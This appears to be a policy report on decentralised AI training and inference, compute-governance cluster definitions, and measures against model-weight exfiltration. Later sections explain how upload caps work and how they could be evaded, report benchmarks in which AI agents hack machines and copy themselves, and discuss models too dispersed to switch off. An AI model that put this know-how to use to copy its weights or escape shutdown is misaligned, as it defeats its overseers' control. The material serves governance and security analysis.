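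Pluralis's pipeline method lets people with consumer GPUs join a training run. Epoch AI lists the company's first 8-billion-weight model among the largest decentralised runs up to 2025. Pluralis then opened a run of a 7.5-billion-weight model to the public. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part, some on connections as slow as 80 Mb/s. Compression cut the time needed to pass the activations for one text to the next stage from about five seconds to 0.05 seconds at 100 Mb/s. Unreliable machines were harder to deal with, and in some rounds a participant managed to average its results with only 10% of its peers.

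The company's 2026 run went better. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s, and the training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run. But the 330 machines together processed only 170,000 tokens per second, which is about as much work as 22 H100s would do at the speed Meta got from its own.

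Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B but was barely trained. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a 16-stage pipeline across five American data centres, with median speeds of 1,322 Mb/s down and 856 Mb/s up. The GPUs spent 82% of their time in the training phase, and during that phase they ran at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place. The company behind it, Macrocosmos, rented all the hardware and stopped training after two days to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, reaching the usual 20 tokens per weight would have taken seven years.

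### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that internet training can produce a competent model. Anyone with suitable hardware could join through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, and at least 70 participants did during the run. A program called a validator checked whether each participant's update lowered the model's loss on sample text, then chose up to 20 updates to include in each round.

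Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training (30 inner steps) and 70 seconds of communication, so participants spent 94.5% of their time computing. Each participant sent only one in every 64 values of its update, using 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position. This made the update 146 times smaller than a full one at 32 bits per weight.

However, the reported link speeds don't fit the reported time. Lidin and colleagues say that no participant exceeded 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. At those speeds, uploading a compressed update of about 2 GB would take 143 seconds, and downloading updates from 19 other participants would take ten minutes. Participants would then have spent only about 62% of their time computing. The figures roughly agree if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, for a total of 4 Gb/s down and 0.9 Gb/s up. Anyone planning a similar run should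 assume it needs the higher speeds.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly ahead of two conventionally trained models of similar size, Llama 2 70B (65.6%) and K2 (65.5%). It did a little worse than both on some other tests. Llama 2 70B took nearly twice as much compute, but it dates from 2023, and Covenant's developers had better data. They also finished training on a mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics, which tends to raise test scores. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thinks people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024. The result shows that training over slow links can still produce a capable model, but not exactly how much the slow links reduced its quality, because nobody trained the same model on the same data in one data centre.

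No decentralised run with published figures has used more compute since. Covenant's developers left Bittensor, and the network's remaining participants planned a model with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). A contest followed, in which contributors took turns training the current best model on their own hardware, and a new version replaced it only if it predicted text measurably better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded over 70 days. The winning model has 8.6 billion weights and scored 75.3% on MMLU, higher than Covenant-72B.

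This method hardly needs fast links, since contributors exchange only finished copies of the model, but it also doesn't pool their chips. More than nine in ten challenges failed, and the work behind them contributed nothing to the final model. The developers disclose neither the training data nor the compute, so the score is weak evidence of what decentralised training can achieve. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a starting checkpoint for a successor with 110 billion weights, which are still random and untrained.

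### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than ordinary training because most of the computation goes into generating answers, which doesn't require exchanging gradients. It is easier to split between data centres for the same reason.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used this approach to improve QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Each training step worked as follows:

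1. A central cluster sent the latest weights to relay servers, and contributors downloaded them. The 62 GB took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 Mb/s.
2. Contributors ran the model on mathematics and coding problems. The software assigned the problems, so that nobody could pick easy ones.
3. Contributors returned their answers with a compact record of the model's internal calculations. Validators used the record to check that they had run the right model, which takes as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the answer.
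4. The central cluster gathered 4,096 checked answers, 16 for each of 256 problems, and used them to update the weights.

The process was *asynchronous*, meaning that contributors could work with weights up to two steps out of date while the cluster went on training. In the main run, each broadcast took 14 minutes, and enough checked answers arrived about 29 minutes after it ended. The total of 43 minutes was almost exactly the length of two 21-minute training steps, so the cluster rarely had to wait.

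The return traffic is tiny. If all 4,096 answers were 10,000 tokens long, at four bytes per token, they would total 164 MB, about 1/380 the size of one copy of the weights.

Contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, partly because many answers are useless for training. If all 16 answers to a problem earn the same score, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them, and the software discards the group. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the share of computation used to generate answers to grow as models work on harder problems and succeed less often.

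INTELLECT-2 improved little on QwQ-32B, the model it started from. It scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B. The exam has 30 questions, so the difference is less than one question. The gain on the 2025 exam was 0.1 points, and INTELLECT-2 did worse than QwQ-32B on a test of following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite later testing in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They could not tell whether this was due to decentralised training or a more general problem with reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. INTELLECT-2 therefore shows that the logistics of decentralised training work, but it does not show that the method produces better models.

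The amount of data needed to send the weights has since fallen sharply. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights that contributors receive don't change from one step to the next. Reinforcement learning makes very small adjustments, and most of them disappear when the trainer rounds the weights to 16 bits. Sending only the weights that changed cut each update for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 GB to 140 MB, with no loss of accuracy. With updates 50 seconds apart, keeping the GPUs busy 90% of the time then takes 0.2 Gb/s instead of 20 Gb/s. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports similar reductions, of 60 to 101 times, for models with up to 671 billion weights.

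For INTELLECT-2, a hundredfold saving would cut the 62 GB to 620 MB. The median American connection could download that in 35 seconds, compared with almost an hour for the full weights. A contributor would still need enough memory to run the model, and would have to download a full copy when joining.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs were growing fivefold a year. The biggest decentralised runs were then about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years (Epoch AI says five and a half).

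Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, though not because of bandwidth. Its bandwidth estimate starts from INTELLECT-1. Using 4-bit values and sending a quarter of them would cut the traffic eightfold, so the same links could serve a model eight times larger, trained with 64 times the compute. Overlapping the exchange with training would allow a model twice that size. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is 3% of Grok 4's compute, but other methods could reduce traffic further.

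The harder problem is gathering enough chips. Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate how many a decentralised network could attract:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second at its peak. Over 100 days, that would be about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4.
- The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI site, which could do a run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

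By these measures, decentralised runs could grow by another 50 to 5,000 times. Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current pace. But at that pace, 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Decentralised training needs five years to catch up, so it would reach either limit first. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that it won't catch up this decade.

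### Which trend has broken

The faster growth seems to have ended already. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out 15 months later, so compute grew about 5-fold a year, no faster than at the frontier. If runs had grown 20-fold in the year since the forecast, the largest would now be near 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Instead, the gap with the frontier has widened from about 1,000 times to about 2,700 times. Early growth was probably a poor guide, because projects that start on a handful of graphics cards can grow enormously by moving to data centre chips, but only once. A larger run could still be in progress, with its figures not yet published.

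The starting point was also lower than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that the network training Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, or 1/300 of the speed of a leading data centre. At that speed, the whole run would have taken six days. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply a speed of about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, less than 1/4,000 of the data centre's.

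Money is the main obstacle. Cruz puts the rental price of a machine with eight B200s at about $50 an hour. A Covenant participant processed 11.8 million tokens per round, so the run took about 33,000 machine-hours, or about $1.6 million at that price. Matching the largest models of 2026 would take 2,700 times as much, or about $4.5 billion. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the leading start-ups in the field had raised a total of $145 million.

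Using idle chips could lower the cost. Running 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 for 100 days, at the speed Meta achieved, would perform 5.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about as much as training Grok 4 took. But their owners have other uses for them. Cloud companies already sell spare hours at discounts of up to 90%, according to Cruz, but they can take the chips back at short notice. Even at a 90% discount, the $4.5 billion run would cost $450 million, and an order that large would push prices up.

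Using volunteers' gaming computers would cost less but provide much less compute. Folding@home had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues, who warn that protein simulation and AI training are too different for a direct comparison. Agora's results are a better basis for an estimate. If 280,000 machines each did as much work as Agora's 330 contributors did on average, they would perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, which is three times Epoch AI's figure and a twentieth of the compute used in the largest 2026 runs.

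The Bitcoin comparison shows how much people will invest when a network pays them. It doesn't show how much hardware is available for training, because Bitcoin machines can't train AI models. An organisation able to raise $30 billion for training would also have little reason to spread the work over the internet. Epoch AI itself expects the leading companies to keep building data centres because data centres are more efficient.

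### Whether bandwidth really is no obstacle

Epoch AI's claim about bandwidth holds for small data centres but not for homes. Suppose a project scaled up Covenant's methods to 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, in the same number of days:

1. With 2,700 times the compute, the model would be about 52 times larger, at 3.7 trillion weights.
2. Every participant holds a full copy. At ten bytes per weight, that is 37 TB, which would take roughly 200 B200s instead of eight.
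3. By the rule in the previous section, in which a tenfold larger model needs 50 times the bandwidth, each participant would need about 830 times as much as before. Covenant's participants uploaded 2 GB every 20 minutes, an average of 13 Mb/s, so the new figure is about 11 Gb/s.
4. Exchanging data every 300 steps instead of every 30 would reduce this to 1.1 Gb/s, at some cost in quality.

A business can buy a connection like that, but the run would need about 1,800 such participants, each with a cluster worth millions of dollars. It would also need about four times the compute of a conventional run, by Epoch AI's rough rule for the quality lost by adding copies. A pipeline like Pluralis's would let households take part, though nobody has completed a run that way with even a hundredth of the compute in this example.

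Reinforcement learning changes the estimate more than any compression method could. If a developer used half of a model's training compute for it and divided the work as INTELLECT-2 did, scattered machines with ordinary internet connections could do about 40% of all the computation. A project can also skip the first stage of training by starting from a model that someone else has released, as INTELLECT-2 did, but it would still need chips for the remaining training. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

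### The case for decentralised training

Advocates mainly want to widen access. Avraham and colleagues argue that only a few groups can assemble the clusters that leading models require, while a vast number of privately owned GPUs go unused for training. In their system, no participant holds the complete model, so contributors keep control of something valuable and could earn money from it. This would give open projects a source of income they now lack.

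Kryś and colleagues also argue that collectively owned models could keep economic and political power from concentrating in a few companies, and that decentralised methods could use data people won't hand over, such as private conversations or readings from cars, because the training can take place where the data is. Countries could also cooperate on a model without sending their data abroad. The privacy argument is the strongest, since a large data centre can't offer the same privacy, but the runs described here all trained mainly on public text or on set problems.

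The access argument is weaker in practice because, as Cruz points out, almost no one can afford to join a run like Covenant's, even though its rules let anyone do so. Macrocosmos's alternative, 16 separate A100s for $20 an hour, costs less to join. But by NVIDIA's rated speeds, those A100s together do less than a third of the arithmetic of eight B200s, so each operation costs more.

Donated hardware can support larger training runs. In August 2026, the Marin project, which began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token, and is publishing its code, data and results as it goes. A foundation set up by NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife donated the computing time, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*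 (2026) puts the hardware at 11 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 system and the planned compute at 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This single donation thus provides more than five times the compute of the largest decentralised run, but it makes the project dependent on one donor, which advocates of decentralised training want to avoid.

### The worry about oversight

Epoch AI notes that watching large data centres does not let regulators reach models small enough for a decentralised network to train. At present, these networks can train models using up to about a twentieth of the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A network with Folding@home's computing power could cross the threshold in less than two months.

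Kryś and colleagues expect the methods to make models harder to shut down and to spread advanced capabilities to more people, especially through reinforcement learning and other work on finished models. They do not conclude that governments should intervene now, since intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime.

For now, a government could also act against the Covenant, Pluralis or INTELLECT-2 runs by approaching one company. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. Pluralis operates the service that admits new machines to its network, and INTELLECT-2 depended on a central cluster and relay servers.

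## Judging where a model can be copied and run

An AI *agent* is a model that acts through software, for example by running programs, sending emails or renting servers. Agents with fixed weights have no gradients to exchange, so they can spread over links that are too slow for training. Their traffic consists of the weights (when someone copies the model), the activations passed between machines sharing one copy, and the messages agents send each other. These differ so much in size that each needs its own estimate.

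### Copying the weights

The time to copy a file as large as a model's weights is the file's size divided by the bandwidth of the slowest link on the route.

| Bandwidth | 27 billion weights at 16 bits (54 GB) | 744 billion weights at 4 bits (372 GB) | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 43 seconds | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 60 Mb/s | 2 hours | 14 hours | 37 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 5 days | 34 days | 93 days |

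Households can download a model faster than they can upload one. At the median American download speed of 143.5 Mb/s, a terabyte takes about 15 hours.

Each finished copy can also become a source for others. If every copy sent its terabyte of weights to one new place per round at 60 Mb/s, ten rounds would take about 15 days and produce 1,024 copies. Finding the chips would be much harder than moving the data, because each copy needs at least 13 H100s to hold it, and 1,024 copies would occupy more than 13,000.

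### Capping outbound traffic

A developer that keeps its weights secret can make copying much slower by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard called ASL-3, meant mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers other than governments. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on *egress bandwidth*, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, stealing them would cause unusual traffic, which security systems could block. Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and expected to tighten them until an attacker would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of Anthropic's systems.

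Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total amount of data that inference servers can upload. Customers mostly receive text, which takes up far less space than the weights. An AI company might therefore be able to keep serving them under a cap so low that even an attacker in full control of the servers couldn't copy the weights out.

How well this works depends on how much text the company sends. Suppose its servers produce a million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 32 Mb/s, and a cap at that level would let out a terabyte in 2.9 days. An attacker who could divert only 1% of the traffic would need 290 days. A single server producing 5,000 tokens per second would take more than a year and a half to send a terabyte, even if it sent nothing else. Separate caps on each server are therefore safer than one large cap for the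 whole company, though an attacker who controlled many servers could take part of the file from each.

A thief could also cut the 93 days in the table to 23 by rounding the 16-bit weights to 4 bits before copying them, and an insider could avoid the network altogether by carrying out a disk. Splitting a training run between sites makes a cap harder to apply because the links between the sites have to be fast. WhiteFiber's 136 Tb/s link, for example, could carry a terabyte in 0.06 seconds. The developer would have to secure both ends of such a link and apply the cap to connections from those sites to anywhere else.

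A LessWrong review of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* credits the post with inspiring work on "inference verification", which checks that outgoing answers really came from the model, since an attacker could try to disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. The reviewer thinks preventing theft is probably worthwhile, but acknowledges the argument that strong security could make an AI race worse by making it safer to take part.

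Caps on data transfer protect only large files, such as model weights. They don't protect *algorithmic insights*, the methods a developer uses to build its models, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are also in code, documents and employees' heads. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) developed a framework of security levels for weights, and RAND, its publisher, later extended the framework to algorithmic insights.

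Caps also don't help once a developer has published the weights, because anyone can then download them and pass them on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. If the gap stays that short, keeping one model's weights secret delays the spread of similar capabilities by only months.

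### Running one model over several machines

Someone who has a model's weights may not have a machine large enough to run them, and memory is a bigger obstacle than speed. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) cites work showing that an RTX 3070, an ordinary gaming card, has enough processing power to run one inference step of a model with 176 billion weights in under a second. The card has far too little memory to hold that model. In *DeServe*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that Llama 3 70B needs about 130 GB of memory, which takes two H100s or eight RTX 4090s.

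Over the internet, the practical way to split a model is a pipeline. Every token passes through all the machines in turn, and the last one sends the result back to the first. For a single conversation,

tokens per second = 1 ÷ (machines × delay between machines + computing time)

If a model is split across eight machines with a 50 ms delay on each link, one trip around all eight takes 0.4 seconds, so a conversation gets at most 2.5 tokens per second, however fast the chips are. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) gives the example of two machines with a 100 ms delay between them, which can produce at most 5 tokens per second. A single H100 could in theory produce 121 tokens per second with Llama 2 13B, which fits on one chip.

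At 2.5 tokens per second, a person would find the wait annoying. An agent working unattended would still write 216,000 tokens a day.

Total output can be much higher with many conversations, because a machine that is waiting for one conversation can work on others. Processing conversations in batches also adds little time. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, producing one token for each conversation took 67 ms for a single conversation and 89 ms for a batch of 128. Most of that time is spent reading the weights from memory, which the chip does only once per batch. If the eight machines in the example handled 400 conversations at 2.5 tokens per second each, they would produce 1,000 tokens per second in total.

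Memory limits how far this can go. For each conversation, the machines store intermediate results from all its earlier tokens (the *KV cache*). For Llama 3 70B, these take up 1.25 GB per 4,096 tokens. Prime Intellect argued that dividing conversations into several batches would gain nothing, because the batches would have to share the same memory, so each would be smaller but take almost as long to process.

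Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by moving the caches of waiting conversations into the computer's ordinary memory, which left room for large batches. They tested this on machines near the east and west coasts of the United States, with a delay of 58 ms. A standard pipeline program fell from 89 tokens per second with the machines in one place to 37 with them on opposite coasts, while their system fell only from 445 to 434. With a simulated delay of 256 ms, their system produced 443 tokens per second.

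Larger batches need more bandwidth, though. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran a model with 30 billion weights on three machines. For 32 conversations, each machine sent 416 KB to the next for every round of tokens. That takes at least 166 ms at 20 Mb/s, compared with about 5 ms for one conversation. By compressing the data and overlapping transfers with computation, the system generated 67 tokens per second at 20 Mb/s, 1.76 times the speed of an earlier system.

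Using fewer machines in each pipeline also helps. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Parallax* that each extra machine usually adds more communication time than it saves in computing time. Their software therefore builds several short pipelines, each within one region if possible, instead of a single long one.

### Guessing ahead

The formula for a single conversation assumes that each trip through the machines produces one token, but *speculative decoding* can produce several. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own choices.

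The programmer leyten used this method in *Shard* (2026) to run GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, on six workstation graphics cards spread across the United States. A seventh machine ran the draft model. Round trips between the machines took 22 to 75 ms. The speed rose in stages:

1. Without guessing, the system produced 1.87 tokens per second.
2. The draft model alone raised this only to 1.99.
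3. Sending results straight from the last machine to the first, instead of back along the chain, raised it to 2.94.
4. Starting new checks before the earlier ones had returned raised it to 16.6.
5. A faster draft model raised it to about 30.

Most of the gain came from keeping several checks in transit at once, but distance still mattered. In a test with a 120-billion-weight model on three RTX 4090s, leyten moved the coordinating machine closer to the others, which cut the trip time from 174 to 102 ms and increased the speed from 29 to about 40 tokens per second.

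Guessing ahead uses extra bandwidth because the machines must also send data for guesses that turn out wrong. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 32 conversations at 250 Mb/s, guessing ahead reduced the speed from 95 to 75 tokens per second. It works better for a few conversations over long distances than for many conversations over slow links.

The table also includes *Prima.cpp* (2026), which runs models on ordinary home devices connected by Wi-Fi.

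| Source | Weights | Machines and links | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 70 billion | US east and west coasts, 58 ms | 434 tokens/s in total |
| Tong and colleagues | 32 billion | Seven gaming cards in several data centres, 10 ms | About 0.4 requests/s |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 billion | California, New Jersey and Canada, 280 to 643 Mb/s | 108 tokens/s over 32 conversations |
| leyten | 744 billion | Six workstation cards across the US, 22 to 75 ms | About 30 tokens/s |
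| Prima.cpp | 70 billion | Four home devices | 1.5 tokens/s |

These speeds are not directly comparable because the models and hardware differ. Chen and colleagues' 108 tokens per second is also a total across conversations, each of which gets only 3.4. They recommend such systems for work that can wait, like processing large sets of documents.

### Messages between agents

Agents that communicate in text need very little bandwidth. An agent writing 10 tokens per second produces about 40 bytes per second, so a million agents would send 320 Mb/s, which one median AT&T fibre connection can upload. Images and video would take much more bandwidth. Sending every message to every agent would too, though no agent could read the messages of a million others.

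AI agents can run far from the people they work for. A data centre 10,000 km away delays the start of a reply by about 100 ms, but the tokens then arrive as fast as the model produces them. A country can therefore use models that run on another continent.

Chips and memory set a much tighter limit on the number of agents. Suppose a million agents all run Llama 3 70B at once, and each keeps 32,768 tokens of its work in memory:

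1. Each agent's cache takes 8 × 1.25 GB, or 10 GB.
2. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. The weights take 130 GB, which leaves room for 51 agents.
3. A million agents need about 19,600 servers, or 157,000 H100s.

That is 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Eight RTX 4090s have only 192 GB of memory, which leaves room for six agents after loading the weights. A million agents would need about 1.3 million of those cards.

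The estimate leaves out the memory needed for the calculations themselves, so an operator would need somewhat more chips. But agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish, and the operator could move their caches into ordinary memory during those waits to serve more agents with the same chips.

### Whether models can set up copies themselves

So far, a person has done the copying, but researchers have also tested whether models could do it. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides the problem into 20 groups of tasks, which cover obtaining weights, money and computing power, setting up copies, and keeping them running. Given ten tries at each task, the best model passed more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups. It passed more than half of the hardest versions in nine groups.

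Success rates on 11 of those groups rose from below 5% for the best model of early 2023 to above 60% for two models by summer 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models were best at obtaining computing power and weakest at setting up copies and keeping access to them. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions at that time, and had seen no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously.

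A later test by Palisade Research, a non-profit, covered more of the process in one task. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The top-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had no access to its own weights, so it copied an open model from the Qwen family instead. The high score is therefore weak evidence of whether a closed model could steal its own weights.

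*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the paper on the test, reports that a Qwen model with 27 billion weights needed only one A100 to run and copied itself in 33% of attempts. A Qwen model with 122 billion weights succeeded in 6% to 19%. At 16 bits per weight, the smaller model could be copied over a 60 Mb/s link in two hours. A terabyte model would take far longer to copy and could run in far fewer places.

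### Whether anyone could switch a model off

Some proposals for managing catastrophic risks from AI depend on being able to shut down a dangerous model. Kryś and colleagues worry that if a model were trained or run on a peer-to-peer network, there would be no company to order to stop and no central server to disconnect. Supporters of decentralised AI acknowledge this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

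People can already pool their machines this way with *Mesh LLM*, public software that lets a user join a shared network with one command and run models too large for a single machine. Owners may also have a financial reason to take part. Wu and colleagues estimate that eight RTX 4090s earn about $0.35 an hour from mining cryptocurrency, while renting the same number through one marketplace costs $5.52 an hour. A network that paid a little more than mining could attract owners and still undercut the rental price.

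Kryś and colleagues also give the main reply to this worry. Publishing a model's weights doesn't spread its capabilities on a large scale, because running many copies takes specialised chips. These chips are usually in large clusters that few can afford, and a government can intervene at those clusters.

The memory estimate above supports the reply for very large numbers of agents, because holding as many agents as a big data centre would take a volunteer network larger than any so far. If Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs had all been RTX 4090s, they could have held about 210,000 of the agents in the example. The 1,700 consumer GPUs that joined Pluralis's public training run could have held about 1,300.

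The reply is much weaker if a few agents could do serious harm. Leyten's six graphics cards were enough to run a model with 744 billion weights, and a government could hardly find every group of six cards. The reply will weaken further as cards gain memory and small models become more capable.

Existing networks still have weak points that a government could exploit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design still matches tasks with machines centrally, and leyten had yet to build the part of Shard that would let anyone join. Participants can also return false results, and methods of catching them are costly or slow. A government that couldn't shut a network down might therefore disrupt it by adding machines that return false results. Agents that rent computing power are easier to stop, because the cloud company can close the account.

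## Defining the cluster that a rule covers

A government that wants owners to report large clusters, or to keep them where inspectors can visit, has to define where one cluster ends and the next begins. Link speed was the obvious criterion when only chips on fast links could train a large model together, but low-communication methods have weakened it. A definition can also use capacity, memory, location or the work the chips are doing. Every criterion includes some harmless groups of chips and excludes some that matter.

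### The American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Department of Commerce to make owners report large clusters. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, set three conditions:

1. The machines were in a single data centre.
2. Data centre networking of over 100 Gb/s connected them "transitively". If machine A had such a link to B, and B to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.
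3. Together they had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI.

Owners had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. Developers also had to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The department was to replace these interim figures and then update them regularly.

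In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) raised the link speed to 300 Gb/s and dropped the condition about a single data centre. Companies would have filed quarterly notices covering their plans for the next six months. The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

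The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and a later order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review every action taken under the revoked order. Neither definition is in force, but both show how much the wording affects which clusters a rule covers.

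The bureau's higher speed threshold would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the location condition would have added others. WhiteFiber's two sites could not have formed one cluster under the order, however fast the link between them. They might have under the proposal, but a company could argue that a cable between two data centres is not "data center networking", a term the proposal still used.

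Neither text specifies where to measure the speed. A server with eight 200 Gb/s ports has 1.6 Tb/s in total, but each port is below 300 Gb/s.

The order repeated the location condition in a section on foreign customers. American cloud companies were to report when a foreigner used their machines to train a model that could help with cyberattacks. Until officials wrote a better test, a model counted if it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and was trained on a cluster in a single data centre. Read literally, the test would not have covered the same model trained across two data centres.

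### Measuring capacity

The order set a threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second but didn't say how to count operations. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Its rated speed doubles again if it can skip zeros in the data (*sparsity*). A multiplication followed by an addition can count as one operation or two. Depending on these choices, the threshold could mean from about 25,000 to 200,000 H100s.

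The proposed rule settled two of the three points by excluding sparsity and counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. That left a range of about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format.

A fixed threshold also covers more owners as chips improve. About 5,700 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would reach 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. They would fill 80 racks and draw about 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre today.

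A drafter can work out a suitable capacity from the size of run that the rule is meant to catch:

capacity = FLOP of the run ÷ (longest likely training time × share of rated speed achieved)

Suppose a regulator wants to be sure that no unreported cluster can do a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a year at half its rated speed. The limit would have to be 6.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, or about 320 H100s using 8-bit numbers. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the limit would be about 3,200 H100s.

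The order's limit was much looser. A cluster just below it, running at 40% of its rated speed, could have finished a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. The developer would still have had to report the model, so the gap mattered only if the developer also failed to do so.

### The MIRI draft

The strictest definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They first published the draft in November 2025 and have since revised it. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

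The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and require monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that further training of existing models could use at most 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The cluster rule applies to any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they meet any one of three tests:

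- They are in the same physical place.
- The bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gb/s.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

The draft avoids the problem of number formats by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations per second, so the score is the same.

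Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to fit the limits on training. Training alone at half its rated speed with 8-bit numbers, a cluster of this size would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals owned that many.

The limit is also close to the lowest that anyone could enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. But they accept that the limit may have to fall to eight.

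The memory test is meant for clusters of chips that have a lot of memory for their speed, which can stay under a limit on computing capacity and still hold a large model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommended adding a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s, and the revised draft has one. Rahman also works at MIRI, so this is an internal correction, not an outside endorsement.

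### Housing chips in monitored facilities

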